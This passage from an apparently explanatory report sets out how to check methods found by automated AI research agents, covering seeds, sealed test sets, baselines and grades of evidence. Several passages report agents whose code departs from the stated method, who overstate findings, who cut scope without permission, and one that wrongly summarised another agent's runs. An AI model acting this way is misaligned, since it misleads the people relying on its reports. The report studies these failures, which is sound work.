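For an original experiment with 3 seeds per arm and the same standard deviation of 1.5, the limit is about 1.9 points. If the repeat finds a gain of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.6, the one-sided upper limit is 1.5, so the gain is significantly below 1.9 even though a useful gain of 1 point remains possible. This is a fair criticism of the original experiment only if the repeat used the same testbed, because the true gain may be smaller in a new setting.

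### How often agents fail in execution

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave eight combinations of language model and agent software 100 research tasks from seven sciences. An AI judge then compared each agent's report with its code, data and logs, looking for 45 kinds of failure. Several of these can hide a working method:

| Failure | All 800 runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.7-max |
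|---|---|---|---|
| Code differs from the stated method | 72.1% | 63% | 87% |
| Strong baselines or ablations missing | 46.8% | 47% | 46% |
| Unhandled errors or unstable calculations | 25.8% | 8% | 44% |
| Plan needs far more time or compute than available | 9.9% | 3% | 24% |
| System error mistaken for a failure of the algorithm | 6.4% | 2% | 8% |

Opus 4.8 had far fewer crashes and infeasible plans than Qwen, but its code still departed from the stated method in most runs. A log without error messages is therefore weak evidence that the agent tested the stated method.

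In one run, the task was to help a robot pick objects out of bins. The agent reduced the images from 4,056 × 3,040 pixels to 64 × 64 and trained for 12 passes over the data, where the published study had used 139. The published method had succeeded 82% to 91% of the time, and the agent's version never succeeded. The agent listed these differences, then declared the hypothesis falsified "in its strong form". In another run, an agent's own abandoned processes were blocking the graphics processor. The agent briefly identified this as the cause of the slowdown, but still decided that the best image-restoration models were impractically slow on that hardware and switched to a weaker one.

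The percentages don't measure how often agents reject working methods. A run can contain a fault that didn't affect its conclusion, and many faults made results look better than they were. Findings were overstated in 78.1% of runs. The judge also made mistakes. When Fei and colleagues compared it with human experts on 50 runs, about 85% of the failures it reported were real, and it found 81% of the failures the experts had identified.

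Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, came closer to measuring lost gains, because they used improvements that were already known to work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the least time. For each of 19 records, an agent received the previous record's code and had to reproduce the next improvement. The score was the share of the speedup it recovered:

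$$\frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

where $t_{\text{old}}$ and $t_{\text{new}}$ are the training times of the two records and $t_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's time. With pseudocode, a written explanation and a short paper about the improvement, the best agent recovered 46% on average. Without any description, no agent recovered more than 20%. Anyone who had judged these improvements by the agents' versions would have credited them with less than half of their value. When the best agent had to build each improvement on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third.

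Those agents ran on models from early 2025, such as o3-mini, and later models are better at engineering. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turns models' ideas into code and runs the experiments. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, with Claude 4.5 models, the system executed over 90% of ideas for pre-training a language model, though a program can run without implementing the idea faithfully. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) also found that agents could debug code and manage long training runs without help, and traced their failures mainly to poor judgement, such as not finding a new approach after their hypotheses had failed.

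An automated research agent can end up testing a different method from the one proposed. Three of Trehan and Chopra's four attempts at fully automated research failed during implementation or evaluation. In one, the agent was supposed to combine a learned model of an environment with a planner that searches through possible actions. Training hit time limits after only 1% of its steps, so the agent replaced the planner with a simpler, standard algorithm. A null result from that code would not show whether the planner works.

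Agents often leave a record of such changes. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 submissions from nine agents and found that the agents repeatedly documented unmet requirements instead of meeting them, or cut the scope of the work without permission. A quick first check on any null result is therefore to search the logs for reduced datasets, shortened training and replaced components.

Some ideas fail even when capable people carry them out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each executed a randomly assigned idea, written either by an expert or by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after execution, and scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas. Random assignment should have made the researchers in the two groups about equally capable, so a difference in their skill is unlikely to explain the larger drop.

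### When to stop blaming the implementation

Duhem's point lets anyone defend a favourite method indefinitely. If the retuned filter fails, its defenders can suggest that the model was too small, and if it fails again on a larger model, that the data were too clean. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists are right to protect a good theory from early failures in this way, as long as each new assumption predicts something new and some of those predictions come true. He called a series of theories progressive if it keeps meeting this condition and degenerating if it only explains away failures.

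Astronomy has an example of each outcome. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was responsible and calculated its position. Astronomers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody could confirm that it existed, and general relativity eventually explained the orbit without it. Both attempts to save Newton's theory were reasonable because astronomers could tell from them where to look for the proposed planet.

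Psychologists had a similar argument after 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published experiments and only about 36% gave a significant result again. Some researchers blamed hidden moderators, which are unnoticed differences between the original study and the repeat, such as the participants' culture or the exact wording of a question. In *Many Labs 5* (2020), Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested this explanation on ten of the experiments. The original researchers had raised plausible concerns about the plans for repeating these ten. Experts reviewed and revised the procedures, and several laboratories ran both the old and new versions. The revisions made almost no difference. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.05 with the revised procedures and 0.04 with the unrevised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

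A rule for automated research follows from these cases: anyone who blames the implementation must name, before the next run, a result that would refute that explanation. For the filtering rule, with a smallest useful gain of 1 point, the list might look like this:

| Explanation for the failure | Next test | Result that refutes the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The new code has a bug | Run it on the original testbed | It reproduces the 2.5-point gain |
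| The rule can't spot wrong labels in the new data | Compare its scores with 500 labels checked by hand | It separates right from wrong as well as it did on the testbed |
| The cut-off is wrong | Try five cut-offs chosen beforehand | The data rule out a 1-point gain at all five |
| There were too few seeds | Run 28 seeds per arm | The upper limit on the gain is below 1 point |

When a test refutes an explanation for the failed transfer, the team crosses it off the list and can't use it again. Once the list is empty, the team treats the method as a genuine failure in that setting, and reconsiders only if someone proposes a new explanation with its own test.

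Some attempts to rescue a method by modifying it succeed. Muon began in the NanoGPT speedrun, on a model with 124 million parameters. *MuonAll* (2025) recounts how other researchers later scaled it up by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of its updates for each parameter. They then put the modified optimiser to a test it could have failed, using it to train a model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

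*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested 20 newer changes to the Transformer with one fixed training recipe. Only two brought a significant improvement at 1.2 billion parameters, and one of them broke down at 3 billion with all three seeds, always between steps 2,800 and 3,500. That failure is too regular to be bad luck, but the recipe could still have caused it. A researcher who suspects the learning rate could predict that halving it will prevent the breakdown, and should abandon that explanation if it doesn't.

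The rule should apply just as strictly when the result is welcome. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), agents ran a physics experiment that met all ten accuracy criteria they had set in advance. But two controls failed, so the agent in charge declared the run inconclusive. Another agent traced the problem to a drifting signal, which had jumped by 2.9% when someone switched on the room lights. The agents changed how they took measurements but kept the criteria. Their first pilot run still failed the controls, and the second passed. They then planned a new six-hour experiment and left the verdict on the original run unchanged.

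Repeated attempts to rescue a method after a failed transfer also raise the chance of a false success. An agent can try fifty variations overnight, and picking the best one inflates its apparent performance. A version that finally works therefore needs another run with fresh seeds and data before anyone blames the earlier failures on the implementation.

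## What should be shown before a machine-found method is accepted?

How much evidence a method needs depends on what people claim for it. A search log is enough to support a claim that the method raised a benchmark score by 6 points, but a claim that it will improve a production model requires a test on that model. The four grades below match the evidence to the claim. They combine the controls described so far and are not an established standard.

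### Four grades of claim

| Grade | Claim | Evidence | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | The method raised the score on the search set | The search log | Choosing what the agents try next |
| Testbed | The method improves results on this testbed | Fresh seeds, a sealed set, a baseline with equal tuning and compute, and an ablation | Making the method the new baseline for the search |
| Range | The method works in several named settings | The same comparison in each setting, including data that other people collected | Recommending the method for those settings |
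| Target | The method gives a useful gain where people intend to use it | A comparison there, with a smallest useful gain chosen beforehand and a positive control | Using the method in an expensive training run |

A method does not have to pass the grades in order. A team that has the resources to search in its target setting can test the best method it finds there and make no claim about other settings.

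In Anthropic's April study, the 0.97 result supports only a claim about the score on the original testbed, because nobody has reported a retest on fresh chat data. The August results support a claim that the methods work across a range of settings, since they worked on hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claiming that they work on production models would take more evidence, because Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

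Claims about the search need separate evidence. The closest existing standard is in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which studied systems that try to improve themselves. It separates the claim that the final system is better from claims about the process, such as that rerunning it would produce another gain. To show that a system has become better at making improvements, researchers must run its earlier and later improvement procedures from identical starting points with the same budget. Only 4 of the 26 studies that made this claim had done so.

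### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that each control changes one thing, and that the engineers use the original, working code for everything except the positive control:

| Explanation | Fresh seeds and data | Matched baseline | New dataset | Larger model | Positive control in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in the search | Gain disappears | No real gain to explain | No gain | No gain | Works |
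| Weak baseline or extra compute | Gain stays | Gain disappears | Gain often stays until the baseline is fair | Gain often stays until the baseline is fair | Works |
| Method needs a feature of the original data | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain disappears | Gain stays | Works |
| Method needs a small model | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain disappears | Works |
| Fault in the method's code or settings in the target | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays | Works |
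| Fault in the target's training or scoring system, or too few runs | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays | Fails |

Genuine method failure has no row because it is a verdict about one setting.

Some pairs of explanations predict the same result for a control, so no single control in the table can separate them:

- **A missing feature and poor settings.** If the gain disappears on a new dataset or a larger model, the method may lack something it needs there, or the engineers may have tuned it badly. They have to measure the feature and retune the method.
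- **Leaked answers and a gain specific to one dataset.** Both survive fresh data from the same source and disappear on a new dataset. Someone has to read the code or write new questions of the same kind.
- **New data and a larger model.** If the transfer changes both at once, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4, a null result could come from either. Each change needs a separate test.
- **A lucky seed and a search that fitted its data.** A retest with fresh seeds and fresh data removes both. This matters little to a team that will retrain the method anyway.

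A smaller gain on a new dataset may also mean that the dataset leaves less room for improvement, which a crossed design can reveal.

### A worked case

In this invented case, agents search for the best order for training a small model on a set of mathematics problems. They try 300 orders, and the winner scores 6.0 points above a random-order baseline. The target is a much larger model that will train on a company's own problems. Before running any controls, the team decides that a gain below 1 point is not worth having.

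The winning program also uses a different learning rate, so the team gives the baseline 300 trials of its own settings. It then opens the sealed set once and scores four versions, each trained with 18 new seeds:

| Version | Accuracy on the sealed set (%) |
|---|---|
| Original baseline | 50.0 |
| Tuned baseline | 51.2 |
| Winner | 53.4 |
| Winner's program with a random order | 51.3 |

Scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so each difference between versions has a standard error of 0.5. The winner's gain over the original baseline is 3.4 points instead of 6.0, which suggests that selection inflated the gain by 2.6 points. Tuning the baseline removes another 1.2 points. The remaining 2.2 points come from the order of the problems, because the winner's program does no better than the tuned baseline when the order is random. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.2-point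 gain runs from 1.2 to 3.2, so the testbed claim holds.

The team next trains the small model on three collections of problems from other groups. The gains are 2.5, 1.8 and 1.4 points, each with a standard error of 0.5. Together with the testbed result, they support a range claim for this model on four collections.

The larger model trains in the company's production system. Its scores vary less between seeds, and eight seeds per version give a standard error of 0.3. As a positive control, the team removes duplicate problems, a step that added about 1.5 points to earlier production models:

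| Test on the larger model | Gain (points) | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| New order, original problems | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| New order, company's problems | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Duplicates removed, company's problems | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The positive control worked, so the test could have detected a useful gain. The original small model also gains 2.3 points with the production code, which makes a bug in the ordering code unlikely. The team then tries five speeds, chosen beforehand, for moving from easy problems to hard ones, and the upper limit on the gain stays below 1 point for all five.

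The result counts as a genuine method failure in the target setting. Of the 6.0 points, 2.6 came from luck, 1.2 came from better settings, and 2.0 were lost in the move to the larger model and the company's data. The remaining 0.2 is within the noise of zero. The gain also disappeared when the larger model was trained on the original problems, so the model's size is a more likely cause than the company's data. The team drops the method for the large model and keeps it for the small one.

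Suppose that removing duplicates had gained 0.1 points instead of 1.4, with every other result unchanged. The test would have missed an improvement of about 1.5 points that the team had good reason to expect, so it could also have missed a gain from the new order. Neither null result for the larger model would then count against the method, and the team would repair the test and run it again instead of dropping the method. Since the code works on the small model, they would look for a fault that affects only large ones, such as a scoring script that cuts off their longer answers.

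### What the log should contain

The log should list every candidate, including those that crashed or scored badly, because any correction for luck depends on how many candidates were tried and how much their scores varied. Public records often leave out the failures. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors had set 77 records by March 2026, four of them with help from AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts came before those four (METR, 2026).

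A complete log also makes it possible to compare a search with one that improves nothing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how many changes a loop would accept if it kept every new best score but all the proposals were worthless. With independent errors, the $i$-th score is the highest so far with probability $1/i$. Counting the baseline as the first score, a loop with $N$ proposals accepts on average

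$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1} \frac{1}{i}$$

Under these assumptions, luck alone would produce on average 4.2 apparent improvements in 99 proposals and 6.5 in 1,000. For Karpathy's 700 experiments, the average is about 6, so luck alone would be unlikely to produce the 20 changes that his agent found.

Prime Intellect published the logs and working notes from about 10,000 runs by two agents, Codex and Claude Code, in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The agents were trying to reduce the number of training steps by changing only the optimiser and related settings. Each entry in such a log needs enough detail to explain a poor score. The agents sometimes abandoned a new optimiser without retuning the learning rate, and Codex stopped some runs before their learning-rate schedule had finished.

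Researchers should also record the settings the program actually used, which can differ from those in the configuration file. According to METR, one agent discovered that compiled speedrun code had not been applying a setting for months.

A program should write the log, because agents make mistakes when they summarise runs. Claude told Prime Intellect's researchers that Codex had not repeated any results with several seeds during one phase. Codex had, but Claude missed those runs because their file names ended differently.

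Jain and Linares keep one log of completed experiments and another of every proposal, including invalid ones. Before each run, their agent has to write down a numerical result that would count as failure. This makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result afterwards.

### Committing to the final test

Before anyone opens the sealed set, the team should write down and date its plan for the final test:

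- the exact version of the method's code, and the baseline with its tuning budget
- the metric, the checkpoint and the number of seeds
- the smallest useful gain and the result that would lead to each verdict

The plan should include enough seeds to detect that gain. Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training seeds because a third seed changed one of their findings. Detecting a small gain requires many more.

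A team can change its plan for a good reason, but readers need to know that it did. Hu and Tang planned their main study in advance. They archived the analysis script ten minutes after the study started, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished, and listed their deviations from the plan. In a later experiment, they added four seeds after seeing the results of the first four, and labelled the combined p-values exploratory.

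### Who holds the sealed set, and when to retire it

Someone who neither runs the search nor depends on its success should hold the sealed set. A small team can instead use a separate server that runs the final test and records every access. Either way, agents should not be able to read the files. Sargsyan built a sandbox in which the agent's code can read only the exploration data. Another process loads the validation data after the agent's model is final. In tests, code inside the sandbox could not read the hidden file even when it had the exact path. The sandbox does not protect public data, because an agent can load a copy from a software library or download one.

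A sealed set loses its status for later versions of a method once someone uses its results to improve that method. Even a reply of "pass" or "fail" reveals something. After $k$ such replies, a team may have followed any of $2^k$ paths, each leading to a different next submission. By the same counting argument as for the Ladder, the margin of error for that submission's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

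With 5,000 examples, this margin is 1.9 points for the first submission, 3.3 after ten replies and 4.2 after twenty. These are worst-case figures, but the custodian can use them to set a limit in advance. Once the margin exceeds the accuracy the team needs, the custodian can add the set to the search data and seal a new one. If a loop must approve many changes on the same data, REUSE offers a stricter way to account for each decision.

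A set also needs replacing if its answers leak, if a newer agent may have trained on them, or if its questions are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, are broken. Some of these tasks have tests that reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. Faults like these produce wrong verdicts even in a sealed set that nobody has looked at.

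### What existing practices require

Kaggle's private leaderboard, whose data the organisers hold, tests whether a contestant's predictions are accurate on fresh examples from the same source. It does not test whether the method would work again with a new seed, so it checks only part of the claim that a method works on a testbed.

According to a late-2025 copy of the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024), a new NanoGPT speedrun record must include enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average validation loss is at most 3.28. This guards against lucky seeds, but every record uses the same validation text, so contributors could gradually fit it. The text has more than 10 million tokens, which limits how far luck can move the score.

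The rules waive the statistical test for changes that only make the code run faster, and four records in 2025 qualified. Later tests showed that two of them had an average loss of 3.281, and the other two probably did as well. Jordan and colleagues suspect the cause was another edit, which Jordan made while re-timing an earlier record. They let the records stand. None of the four changes was supposed to affect learning, but a routine retest would have caught the problem.

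Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest in training small language models within ten minutes, also sets a minimum gain. Its documentation page *Record submissions* requires an improvement of at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss), again with p < 0.01. A smaller gain is ineligible no matter how many runs support it. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that coding agents lowered the cost of experiments but made submissions harder to review and score.

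With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before researchers collect the data and agrees to publish the result whatever it is. This format would suit the final test of a method, but not the open-ended search before it, in which each step depends on the last. It would also get failed methods published.

Most published work on self-improving systems leaves out some of these controls. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. An AI assistant did most of the classification. Two human readers checked a random sample, which included some of the other 24 studies:

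| Evidence reported | 90 self-improvement studies | 29 studies checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks never used for selection | 60% | 41% |
| Comparison with a matched budget | 37% | 34% |
| At least two full runs of the search, with separate evaluation | 22% | 14% |
| Null control, such as shuffled feedback | 19% | 28% |

The sample suggests the assistant was too generous about separate test tasks. Hu and Tang also cite Arce's smaller audit of 41 papers, which found that validity controls were often missing. A paper that doesn't report a control can support only a weaker claim, though the omission isn't evidence that its method fails.

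### Matching the evidence to the cost of a mistake

These controls use compute, and a strict test will reject some methods that work. Whether a test is worth running depends on what a wrong decision would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a method works, $B$ its value if it does, and $C$ the cost of adopting it if it doesn't. Suppose the test passes a working method with probability $\pi$ and a worthless one with probability $\alpha$. Compared with adopting the method untested, the test is worth

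$$(1-p)(1-\alpha)\,C - p\,(1-\pi)\,B$$

before subtracting the cost of running it. The first part is the expected loss that the test prevents, and the second is the expected value of the working methods that it rejects.

Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working and would be worth $300,000 if it does. A test passes 80% of working methods and 2.5% of worthless ones. If adopting a worthless method means repeating a $200,000 training run, the test is worth $67,500 on average, before the cost of running it. If the team can undo the mistake for $2,000, using the test loses about $29,000 on average, even if it is free to run, because it rejects some working methods. In that case a score claim is enough, and the team can adopt the method and watch the results.

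Some controls take little compute compared with the search. Hu and Tang's check on unused examples increased the loop's evaluations by only a tenth. Prime Intellect used about 5% of its runs to remove components from winning programs one at a time. Doing this thoroughly on one program, along with some retuning, cut about 20 more training steps, because some of the components were harmful.

Small gains are the hardest to confirm with strict tests, but a team can test several small changes together. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds, detecting a gain of 0.2 points with 80% power takes about 880 seeds per version. If twenty such changes add up to a gain of 4 points, testing them together takes only about three seeds per version. The result supports a claim only about the whole package, not about any individual change.

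Reused benchmarks have mostly held up, which is a good reason not to assume that every search has overfitted. But the controls are still needed, because Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 24 studies whose own experiments showed that some improvements on the search tasks carried over only partly or not at all. In one, a coding agent's accuracy on its 60 search tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, while its gains on two other benchmarks were 10.0 and 13.3 points. In another, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the task they were meant for.

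These 24 cases don't show how often searches mislead, because most of the studies didn't report the scores needed to work it out. Each team can measure this for its own searches by comparing past winners' search scores with their sealed scores. If the two sets of scores have usually agreed, the team can retest only a random sample of new winners when a mistake would do little harm, and keep the full set of controls for methods about to go into an expensive training run.
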